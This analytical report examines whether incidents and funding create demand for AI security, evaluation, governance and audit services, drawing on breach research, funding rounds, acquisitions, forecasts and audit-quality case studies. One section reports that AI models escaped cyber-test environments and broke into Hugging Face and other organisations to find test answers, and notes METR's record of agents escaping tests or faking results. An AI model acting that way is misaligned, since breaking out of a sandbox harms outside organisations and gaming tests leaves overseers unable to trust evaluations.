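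The victims therefore added about 4.1 products, while the firms that reported no attack added nearly 2.7. If the victims would have added that many anyway, about two-thirds of their new products were not a result of being attacked. The remaining difference in product numbers could be due to chance. However, the victims also covered more kinds of protection, such as firewalls and login controls, and that difference was statistically significant.

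This result probably understates the effect of ransomware on the market. Some firms that escaped attack may have bought products because they read about the victims or because an insurer insisted, and the comparison counts those purchases as normal growth. Hajizada and colleagues measured the difference only once, two or three years after the attacks, so they can't say whether the other firms later caught up. They also found that victims moved towards large vendors with many products, which is discouraging for startups that expect incidents to bring them customers.

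*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) found that breached firms became two percentage points more likely to advertise security jobs, with the strongest effect three months after the announcement. The increase was about the same for legal and public relations jobs. When a breach drew a lot of news coverage and online searches, firms put relatively more effort into hiring security staff. Publicity therefore matters as well as formal disclosure. Public companies seem to know this, since the paper cites research showing that they time their announcements for busy news days.

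Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, found that after a breach at a comparable company, firms that had not been breached reported fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls and were more likely to have a cybersecurity expert among their top managers. This is good evidence that disclosure affects firms other than the victim, but a firm can fix its controls and appoint an expert without hiring an outside assessor.

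Some precautions, such as holding more cash, help a firm survive a breach but produce no sales for security vendors. Garg, in *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, found that attacked firms increased their cash from 23% of assets to nearly 27% and kept it high for years. Similar firms nearby also saved more. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that the disclosure laws themselves led firms to hold more cash.

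### Target's stolen cards

In late 2013, hackers used a refrigeration contractor's login to enter the network of Target, a large American retailer. They stole 40 million card numbers and contact details for up to 70 million people. An assessor had certified in September that Target met the card networks' security standard. The company had also bought new detection software, but staff didn't act on its alerts. Because Target already had a certificate and a safety tool, buying another product was not the obvious remedy.

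Target spent more anyway. It appointed its first chief information security officer in 2014 and told Congress that it was bringing forward by about six months a $100 million move to chip cards, which are harder to copy. Target had already planned the move, and the card networks had announced that from October 2015 shops without chip readers would bear more of the cost of fraud.

By early 2017 Target estimated that the breach had cost $292 million in total and expected insurance to cover $90 million of it. Much of the money went on settlements, lawyers and investigators. That May the company agreed to pay 47 states and the District of Columbia $18.5 million and to hire an outside assessor to examine its security. The agreement guaranteed a sale of assurance, but only to one customer and more than three years after the breach.

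Other retailers at least talked about spending more. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* quotes Walmart's technology chief calling for continuous testing after the Target breach. It also gives estimates that world spending on information security grew by 7.9% in 2014 and 8.2% in 2015. Timing is the only evidence linking that growth to the Target breach. Spending was already growing before it, and Home Depot and other companies also had large breaches in 2014. The evidence would be better if spending had risen much faster among American retailers than in other industries.

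### Models that escaped their tests

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, several OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified its models as the cause on 21 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's own models had entered three organisations' systems from an outside supplier's test environment. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic began looking after OpenAI's announcement. One developer's disclosure led a rival to search about 141,000 test records, which is a stronger link than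 timing alone.

Anthropic's search missed a fourth case. The company found the records that contained it in August, while assembling material to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review uncovered the incident, which is a good argument for such reviews. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute also reported an incident on 4 August, from a test in which it had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access.

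These incidents produced few visible sales. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser, presumably for a fee, but did most of the repairs itself, including stricter controls on its infrastructure and stronger protections around tests. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently and published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three of their researchers had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment from OpenAI (METR, 2026), and no commercial assessor earned anything from the investigation.

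SecurityBrief US reports that Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found signs of the problem, and planned tighter controls over outside test environments. Stopping tests reduces evaluators' sales, at least for a while. The tighter controls will presumably become conditions in evaluators' contracts. An evaluator may then have to prove that its test environment cannot reach the internet, which could lead it to buy assurance too.

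METR wants developers to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. If developers agreed to its proposal, they would create regular work for outsiders, though it might not be paid.

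### Laws that followed, or came first

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face break-in. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's draft was dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. The break-in may have helped the bill get attention, but it can't be why the sponsors wrote the bill. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Its reporting requirement excludes incidents during structured testing, so it apparently wouldn't have covered the break-in.

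Illinois enacted its audit law on 6 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, so that law can't be a response to it either. The White House accord came ten weeks after the disclosure, but timing alone doesn't show that the incidents caused the accord.

Who receives a report affects which firms can respond to it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, but the reports are confidential. They could lead officials to change the rules, but they give little reason to buy safety or assurance products to customers and rival developers, who can't read them. Under California's breach law, by contrast, customers received the news, even if many of them ignored it.

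### Security budgets in the autumn

In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. It also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which is a better argument for ordinary security products than for new AI ones.

Surveys don't show a jump in total spending. In a September survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, security budgets rose by 5%, compared with 4% a year earlier (Jones, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, 2026). Budgets had grown by 8% in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*, 2025). Many of the companies had probably set their budgets before July, so the September survey may have been too early to show an effect.

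In October, *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) reported that 87% of 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees expected spending to rise, mainly because of AI-enabled threats and the companies' own use of AI. The survey comes from the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in technology companies that could benefit from higher spending. Most companies were already planning increases before the incidents. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) described a February survey for a security vendor in which 95% of organisations intended to raise their budgets that year. The two surveys asked different people, so the lower figure in October is weak evidence that demand fell, but the surveys do not support the claim that the incidents raised demand.

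The incidents may have had more effect on what companies buy. About seven in ten security chiefs in the IANS survey made AI their top priority for new spending. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that buyers at big companies had significantly raised planned spending on software that monitors employees' use of AI, and on AI models that find security flaws. There is plenty of room for growth, since only 23% of about 300 security leaders surveyed by the consultancy BCG monitored or logged what their AI agents did. But these buyers preferred to get AI security tools from the big AI developers and established security companies, much as ransomware victims had turned to large vendors.

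Nearly all of these products are safety tools. A company frightened by an attack wants to stop the next one, and a certificate helps with that only indirectly. Incidents may therefore increase sales of monitors and filters more than sales of audits, unless customers or regulators start asking for proof. Companies' accounts for 2026, most of which will appear in 2027, should be better evidence of what they bought than surveys of their plans.

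### Accidents that end in a ban

A company can also respond to an accident by no longer using the product. In 2023 Samsung found that engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. It banned such tools on company devices and worked on building its own. A company that has banned chatbots may buy software to block them, but it has no reason to pay for an audit of how they behave.

Lawsuits can have a similar result. After parents sued Character.AI over harm to their children, the company banned under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. It said it would enforce the ban with its own software and outside age-checking tools. The ban therefore created business for firms that sell age checks, but not for firms that test whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

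Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy to investigate an accident in October 2023. One of its cars had hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not properly told regulators about the dragging. But in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, so assessors lost a customer that might have paid them to test its cars for years.

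## Where investors and acquirers have put money

A funding round, like a survey of next year's budgets, shows expected purchases rather than actual ones. Investors can also be right to back a company that will probably fail. A $10 million investment with a 10% chance of returning $200 million is a good bet because it returns $20 million on average, even though the company fails to attract enough customers nine times out of ten.

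### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A valuation is only slightly better evidence than the funding round itself, because it applies the price of a few shares to the whole company. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026) reports that LMArena, which ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Investors bought only about 9% of the company at that price.

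An acquisition is stronger evidence of demand than an investment, because the buyer pays for the whole company and often knows which of its own customers want the product. But the buyer may mainly want the engineers. Revenue is better evidence still, since customers have paid for the product. Software companies usually report annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of their current subscriptions. Renewals are the best evidence, because a firm that renews has used the product and still thinks it is worth the price.

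Many startups publish their revenue growth but not their revenue. HiddenLayer (2026), which protects AI systems from attack, said its recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year. Globes' *AI and agent security co Noma raises $100m* gives a rise of more than 1,300% for Noma, a rival. Neither gives a dollar amount, so tenfold growth could mean going from $300,000 to $3 million or from $3 million to $30 million. HiddenLayer also reported more than 50 new customers, which is more useful because it allows a rough estimate of revenue. If each paid $125,000 a year, about what Palo Alto Networks earns per customer from a competing product, they would bring in roughly $6 million a year, compared with the $100 million HiddenLayer had just raised.

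Zenity (2026), which controls what AI agents can do inside a company, said its revenue had tripled in each of the past two years. Its announcement quotes a satisfied customer, SoftBank Corp., but a sister company, SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, invested in the funding round being announced. The sale is therefore weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unrelated company would be, although Zenity says most of its customers are large companies.

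### What the rounds paid for

Some very large rounds don't belong in a total for this market. Anthropic does safety research, but it sells models. Tenex raised $250 million in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026), but it uses AI to fight ordinary cyberattacks, which doesn't make AI systems safer.

Published lists of deals are much better for finding companies than for measuring growth. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts 33 rounds worth $817 million from January 2025 to March 2026. LMArena accounts for 18% of that, and Airia received another $100 million from its own co-founder. Without those two rounds, the total is $567 million. The list shows funding in the first quarter of 2026 up 244% on a year earlier, but only 55% without LMArena. It also omits Braintrust's and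 Goodfire's large rounds, which the same website reports elsewhere.

Investors have put the most money into AI security, and recently into products that control agents. Straiker finds, tests and protects the agents its customers run (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*). AIR Security sells a firewall that checks an agent's add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Rein Security claims that its revenue has grown eightfold since January (Orbach, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A*). Dante Security links each agent's actions to the employee responsible for it (Orbach, 2026, *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents*).

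| What it sells | Company | Amount raised | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security and filters | Zenity | $125 million | August 2026 | Zenity |
| | HiddenLayer | $100 million | September 2026 | HiddenLayer |
| | Noma | $100 million | July 2025 | Globes |
| | Straiker | $64 million | June 2026 | Dina |
| | AIR Security | $50 million | September 2026 | Townsend |
| | Rein Security | $25 million | October 2026 | Orbach |
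| | Dante Security | $10 million | November 2026 | Orbach |
| Evaluation and monitoring | LMArena | $150 million | January 2026 | New Market Pitch |
| | Braintrust | $80 million | February 2026 | New Market Pitch |
| | Gray Swan | $40 million | May 2026 | New Market Pitch |
| | Fiddler | $30 million | January 2026 | New Market Pitch |
| Governance software | JetStream | $34 million | Early 2026 | New Market Pitch |
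| | Modulos | $10.9 million | Mid-2025 | New Market Pitch |
| Interpretability | Goodfire | $50 million, then $150 million | April 2025 and February 2026 | New Market Pitch |

The six security rounds from June to November 2026 total $374 million. New Market Pitch counted the same amount for ten security companies over the five quarters to March, so the pace of investment has probably picked up.

Investors in evaluation companies seem to be paying for quality control as much as for safety. Developers can use Braintrust to find out why an agent failed, which matters to any software company whether or not the failure was dangerous. Gray Swan, which sells automated attacks on models, is closer to safety research. It says every major frontier developer uses its platform, but there are so few of them that it will need many other customers to justify a $40 million funding round.

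Funding totals for AI governance software depend heavily on what counts as governance. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI governance market?* (2026) puts the sector's funding at $311 million in 2024, $222 million in 2025 and $338 million in the first four months of 2026. The last figure includes Braintrust and WitnessAI, which the same website elsewhere describes as a security business. Without those two companies, it is about $200 million. Products that enforce rules on AI systems or produce evidence of how they behave received 69% of the money, while tools for complying with regulation received 12%.

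European startups raised $69 million for AI governance in 2025 and nothing between January and early May 2026, even though the AI Act should have given them an advantage. EU bodies didn't agree to delay the Act's main duties until May, so the agreement itself can't explain the gap. Investors may have expected the delay, or a few companies may have announced their rounds later.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its valuation reached $1.25 billion in February 2026, but New Market Pitch concedes that interpretability is not the easiest product to sell to companies. The investors are mostly betting that developers will eventually need interpretability to control their models. Anthropic invested in an earlier round and might also be a customer.

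Companies that sell audits and certificates have raised very little. New Market Pitch found no funding round between January 2024 and May 2026 for a company selling only AI audit software. Among firms selling assurance as a service, it found rounds only for Armilla in 2024 and AIUC in 2025.

Auditors' smaller share of venture funding is limited evidence of low demand for audits. An auditor that doubles its clients must hire many more people, while a software company can supply its filter to another customer at little cost. Venture investors therefore prefer filter companies even when demand for audits and filters is equal. Established auditors such as Schellman and the British Standards Institution can also pay for a new AI service out of their existing fees, and that spending doesn't appear as a funding round.

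### Security companies buy the startups

Established security companies have bought many of the startups that sell filters and tests for AI. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and F5 bought CalypsoAI. That September CrowdStrike moved to buy Pangea, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. In April 2026 Palo Alto announced that it would buy Portkey to secure AI agents (MarketBeat, 2026). The research firm Gartner (2026) expects more such purchases.

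Few of these buyers have disclosed what they earned from the deals. Palo Alto Networks has disclosed the most. It reportedly paid $700 million for Protect AI (Zacks, *PANW's AI Threat Defense Expands*), and it sells AI security under the name Prisma AIRS. The company said in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Prisma AIRS had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue and 800 customers within a year of general release, an average of up to about $125,000 per customer.

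The product had a little over 300 customers when the company reported its previous quarter in June, according to MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Most of the rise since then was probably not a reaction to the summer's incidents. OpenAI identified its models as the cause of the Hugging Face break-in only on 21 July, and Palo Alto's financial year ends on 31 July, so customers must have decided on most of these purchases before OpenAI's announcement.

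This is good evidence that companies pay for AI security, but Palo Alto sells many products together. In one $53 million deal, a payments company committed "high-seven-figures" to Prisma AIRS, roughly an eighth to a fifth of the total. When a customer negotiates one price for a package, the seller has some freedom in how it divides the revenue among the products, unlike a startup that sells only a filter.

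Evidence on renewals is weaker. Palo Alto reported net revenue retention above 120% for customers that had standardised on its platforms, which means this group was paying over 20% more than a year earlier, even after accounting for customers that left or cut back. But the figure covers all the products they buy, and Prisma AIRS is only about 1% of the company's newer security business. Few Prisma AIRS customers can have reached a renewal date yet.

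### OpenAI buys a tester

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software attacks a customer's AI application during development to find weaknesses (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents. OpenAI did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* says Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million, and investors reportedly valued it at $86 million in July 2025.

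Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 130,000 developers used the product each month and that teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it. But the basic product is open source, so anyone can run it without paying. These numbers show that developers want to test their applications, but not how many would pay to do so.

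Some evaluators are bought by companies other than AI developers. The Social Market Foundation noted that by 2024 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte had bought Gryphon Scientific, which had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests for biological and other catastrophic risks.

### Why bundling suits filters better than audits

Suppose a startup charges $50,000 a year for a filter, and $15,000 of that pays for finding the customer, passing its security checks and connecting the filter to its systems. A vendor that already runs the customer's firewall avoids most of that cost and can sell the same filter for $35,000. The customer wants fewer bad outputs, so it has no reason to mind buying both products from one company. It might even prefer to, since it would have one contract to manage and one company to call when something breaks.

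Who owns the testing software matters more when the results are used for assurance than when they are used to find faults. A software company that builds an agent on OpenAI's platform can sensibly use OpenAI's testing software to find faults. But if it shows the results to a bank as proof that the agent is safe, the bank has to rely on a test from the maker of the underlying model. OpenAI is not a third party, and it would lose business if its own test made its platform look unsafe.

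Open-source code partly solves this problem because an outside assessor can read and run the tests, but it doesn't help an evaluator get access to other developers' models. Google or Anthropic would have good reason to refuse a company owned by OpenAI early access to an unreleased model. An evaluator of frontier models that joins one developer could therefore lose nearly all of its other customers at once.

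Security vendors have a different conflict of interest. A company that sells both tests and filters gains much more when its tests find problems its filters can block than when they find problems it can't fix. The buyer of a safety tool can tolerate this to some extent because it will see over time whether its losses fall, but a bank reading a test report learns only about the problems the vendor chose to look for.

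Acquisitions may make filters cheaper but leave fewer independent assessors. An acquisition by an audit firm, such as Deloitte's, does less harm to independence, as long as the firm doesn't also sell developers advice on how to pass its assessments.

### Software for a requirement already in force

Vanta and Drata sell compliance automation software, which helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2. It connects to a company's systems, collects the records an auditor will ask for, and warns the company when a control is missing. The assurance itself comes from an accountant, who still has to examine the evidence and sign the report.

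Asplund (2026), in *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, estimates that Vanta's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in April 2026, up about 69% in a year and up from about $40 million in mid-2022. He estimates Drata's at $98 million in January 2025 and that of a smaller competitor, Oneleet, at $9 million later that year. Asplund works for Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, and these figures are Sacra's estimates, so they are weaker evidence than revenue that a listed company reports to its shareholders.

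Gartner expects companies worldwide to spend $275 million on AI governance platforms in 2026. Vanta alone probably earns more than that, mainly because its customers already face a requirement. A startup that needs a SOC 2 report to win a $200,000 contract this quarter can justify spending $20,000 on software that gets it the report sooner. Buyers often want a new report each year, so the startup has a reason to keep subscribing. A company that sells software for the EU AI Act has to persuade customers to spend money now on a duty that begins in December 2027.

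Asplund thinks AI governance will be Vanta's next large market, and that ISO/IEC 42001 will become the "SOC 2 for AI companies". He points out that Microsoft, Anthropic and others have obtained the certificate, which puts pressure on their suppliers. He also thinks Vanta will gain from the scandal at Delve, a cheaper rival accused of supplying nearly identical reports. But part of his argument depended on the AI Act taking full effect in August 2026, which didn't happen, and the Act doesn't require ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

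Vanta can wait for demand for AI compliance to grow because it already has thousands of customers who need other certificates. It can add ISO 42001 to its software and sell it to whichever of them ask. A startup that sells only AI compliance has to survive on investors' money until the rules are in place or customers start buying.

### Investors with more than one aim

Juniper Ventures, an investment firm in San Francisco, invests only in AI assurance, which it defines broadly. It started its first fund in 2024. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. Of that fund's first three investments, only Apollo Research clearly assesses AI. The other two are Alien Labs, which verifies the identities of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs, which develops private AI systems for sensitive data.

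Funds like Juniper can help an evaluator hire staff before it has many customers, but they eventually need to sell their shares at a profit. For a firm like Apollo, the most likely buyers might include AI developers and security vendors, the two kinds of owner that would most damage its independence. Investors who care about safety could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on who may buy the company, though that would make their shares harder to sell.

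DNV has reasons to invest besides the return. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* says that 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because people can't trust the systems to scale safely. It gives no source for this figure, which seems far too high for a single cause. But DNV already sells assurance to industrial customers, and an early stake in AI testing firms could show it which methods to offer them. If a shipping company wants an independent check on an AI navigation system, DNV is an obvious firm to ask.

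DNV's investment is therefore informative about what an experienced assurance company expects to sell. It is also small, one-fiftieth of Zenity's latest round.

### The $276 billion forecast

The $276 billion forecast for 2030 that the Social Market Foundation used in 2024 came from Juniper Ventures, a fund that invests only in this market and gains if other investors believe such a forecast. Juniper's model put the global market at $1.6 billion in 2023, so sales would have to more than double every year for seven years to reach the forecast.

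If the market grew at a constant rate to Juniper's forecast of $276 billion in 2030, it would be worth about $14.5 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2028. Gartner forecasts that spending on securing AI will be $2.8 billion in 2026, about a fifth of Juniper's implied figure, and $7.7 billion in 2028. To reach $276 billion from there, the market would have to grow sixfold in 2029 and again in 2030.

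Differences in definition explain some of the gap. Juniper included secure hardware, tools that identify AI-generated content and techniques for aligning models. Gartner's categories are all software and platforms, with none for audits, certification or insurance. Juniper might also have expected most of the growth to come late. But for the forecast to be on track, the items missing from Gartner's figure would have to be worth nearly $12 billion this year, and nothing in the published revenues suggests that they are.

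Very few companies have published revenues large enough to help account for the $14.5 billion forecast. Besides Prisma AIRS, one example is Pindrop, which detects fake voices and verifies callers for banks and call centres. New Market Pitch reports that Pindrop's annual revenue has passed $100 million. The market would need well over a hundred businesses of that size to reach $14.5 billion, so the forecast looks much too high, even allowing for private companies that don't disclose their revenues.

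More cautious forecasts also disagree with one another. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts spending of $15.8 billion in 2030. At 30% annual growth, that implies $5.5 billion in 2026, twenty times Gartner's figure for governance platforms. Forrester probably includes much of the software used to manage data, privacy and other risks. The research firm Dell'Oro expects AI systems security to grow from almost nothing to nearly $8 billion by 2030, with nearly 60 vendors already competing, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*.

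Gartner's own total also calls for caution, because almost half of the $2.8 billion falls under "Other Securing AI", which Gartner doesn't explain in its announcement. The four categories it names come to about $1.5 billion.

### Which products customers pay for now

The evidence of paying customers is strongest for filters and other AI security tools, where a listed company has reported revenue and several large vendors have made acquisitions. Compliance automation also has many customers, but most of them are buying help with older requirements. Evaluation and monitoring software probably sells well to companies that build AI products, but the best evidence so far is large funding rounds and users who don't pay.

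Companies already buy governance software, but partly because they expect new rules. If the EU postponed the AI Act again, I would expect governance software vendors to lose more business than sellers of filters, whose customers buy them to prevent their own losses. Certification and AI insurance also have named customers, such as Lovable and ElevenLabs, but their sellers have published little about revenue. Wider sales probably depend on large buyers requiring the certificate.

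Interpretability companies depend mainly on investors who expect future returns, while much of the independent testing of frontier models depends on grants. METR has $71 million in recent commitments, more than Straiker raised in June. But Straiker's investors will want to see paying customers within a few years, while METR's donors can keep funding its work even if no developer ever pays for it.

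## When a paying market sells worthless assurance

A market for assurance can grow quickly without producing much reliable evidence. The hypothetical vendor that competed for 40 deals a year paid $50,000 for a certificate that brought in $72,000, a gain of $22,000. Suppose another assessor sells the same certificate for $6,000 after barely looking at the product. If customers can't tell the difference, the cheaper certificate also brings in $72,000, and the vendor gains $66,000. Buying a certificate is therefore not evidence that a vendor wanted to know whether its product was safe.

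A vendor may also want accurate results, because a false pass leaves costly faults in place. It might even buy a strict test whose results it keeps private and a lenient one to show customers.

### When a false pass pays

The assessed firm usually chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement known as auditee pays. Critics point out that the firm wants to pass and can switch assessors if it doesn't like the result. If the people who rely on the report can't judge its quality, assessors will win customers by being cheap and lenient. A thorough assessor will lose business because it has higher costs and disappoints more clients.

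An assessor that cares only about money will give a false pass if B > d·L, where B is the profit from keeping the client, d is the chance that someone discovers the false pass and blames the assessor, and L is what the assessor would then lose in customers, damages and fines. Suppose a client brings in $10,000 of profit a year for five years, so B is $50,000. If d is 1% and L is $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000, so the false pass is profitable. It becomes unprofitable once d rises above 2.5%. Many assessors would refuse to give a false pass even when it is profitable, but their clients can move to an assessor that agrees.

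Assessors' reputations can protect readers who recognise their names and reject reports from lenient ones. Firms would then have to hire a strict assessor to get any benefit from passing. But readers can learn which assessors are lenient only if failures come to light, and wrongful rejections by hiring software rarely do. A shared certificate further weakens each assessor's incentive to be strict. If 100 assessors issue the same certificate and one of them is lenient, the other 99 bear most of the damage to the certificate's reputation.

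Repeat business can make the problem better or worse. An assessor that hopes for another contract from the assessed firm has a reason to please it. But unlike a bank that buys one chatbot, an insurer that reads 500 reports a year and pays the claims can learn which assessors' clients have the most losses.

Liability makes a false pass more expensive for the assessor, even if readers never learn to judge reports. But readers usually have no contract with the assessor, which makes it harder for them to sue, and a small assessor may not have enough money to pay for the harm.

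Voluntary audits of American companies before 1933 suggest that markets where the auditee pays can produce useful information, so worthless assurance is a risk in these markets, not a certainty. Finding out how serious the risk is requires checking the auditors' work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. Most factories in the study were textile plants. Each plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits a year and report to the regulator.

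The scheme already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years, and their members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

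Even so, auditors, plants and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants under the ordinary system paid about $480 for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly put about half of the experiment's 473 plants under a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor about $900 from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned about $700 an audit, and the most accurate half earned $1,050.

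Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Careless mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the limit, so this looks like deliberate false reporting.

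Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the ordinary system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this to about 5%.

The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few ordinary plants had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

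Better reports could change the plants' behaviour because the regulator punished violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Without such penalties, honest audits might have had no effect on pollution.

In Gujarat, officials didn't trust the audits and mostly reviewed them as a formality, but plants kept buying them because the law required them to. When a certificate is voluntary, vendors have no reason to keep paying for it once customers stop believing it. Under a mandate, vendors have to keep paying, so worthless certificates can continue to sell unless someone checks the quality of the work.

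### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, and the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If engineers check the work but plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. An auditor that can't choose its clients will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

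Some evidence suggests that individual parts of the new system mattered, but it is weaker because the researchers did not randomise these comparisons. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system, perhaps because they realised that engineers could check them there too.

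The experiment gives clearer evidence that the new system did more than attract better auditors. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and across the experiment the same firms reported more violations at plants under the new system. They could report truthfully and did so more often when their incentives changed.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Credit ratings and financial auditing are useful comparisons because assessors in those industries had much more valuable reputations to protect.

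### Mortgage bonds and Enron

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned home loans into bonds and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank could approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating. Many investors could hold only highly rated bonds, so they needed a high rating whether or not it was accurate. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

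Some of these ratings were surely honest mistakes, because few people expected house prices to fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the agencies' commercial interests also influenced ratings. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

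The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, over half of it for work other than the audit. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose than to gain from a bad audit. But the Andersen partners who handled Enron's account depended on Enron much more than the firm did. A valuable reputation protects those who rely on an audit only if the people doing it care about that reputation as much as the firm's owners do.

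Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002, after a conviction for obstructing justice that the Supreme Court later overturned. That year the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work and punish bad auditors. The Act also limited the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited. Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the SEC supported the idea. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the reform mainly raised the chance that someone would discover bad work.

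Some evidence suggests that the inspections help. Governments including China's long prevented the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that those the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Differences between countries could explain part of this, but we would expect this result if auditors work harder when an inspector may read their files.

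### The Delve affair

The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies' accounts, but not SOC 2 reports on software vendors. Delve, a startup that sells software for passing SOC 2 and similar assessments, raised $32 million in July 2025. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that Delve produced auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without proper checks. The writer, DeepDelver (2026) in *Delve*, claims to work for one of the startup's customers and to have investigated with people at several others.

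The best-known figure in the Delve affair comes from DeepDelver, which searched 494 leaked SOC 2 files for particular passages and found one sentence about security software in 493 of them. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of the 494 leaked reports were near-identical. The search doesn't establish that, because the files were drafts and two reports can share a sentence while differing elsewhere.

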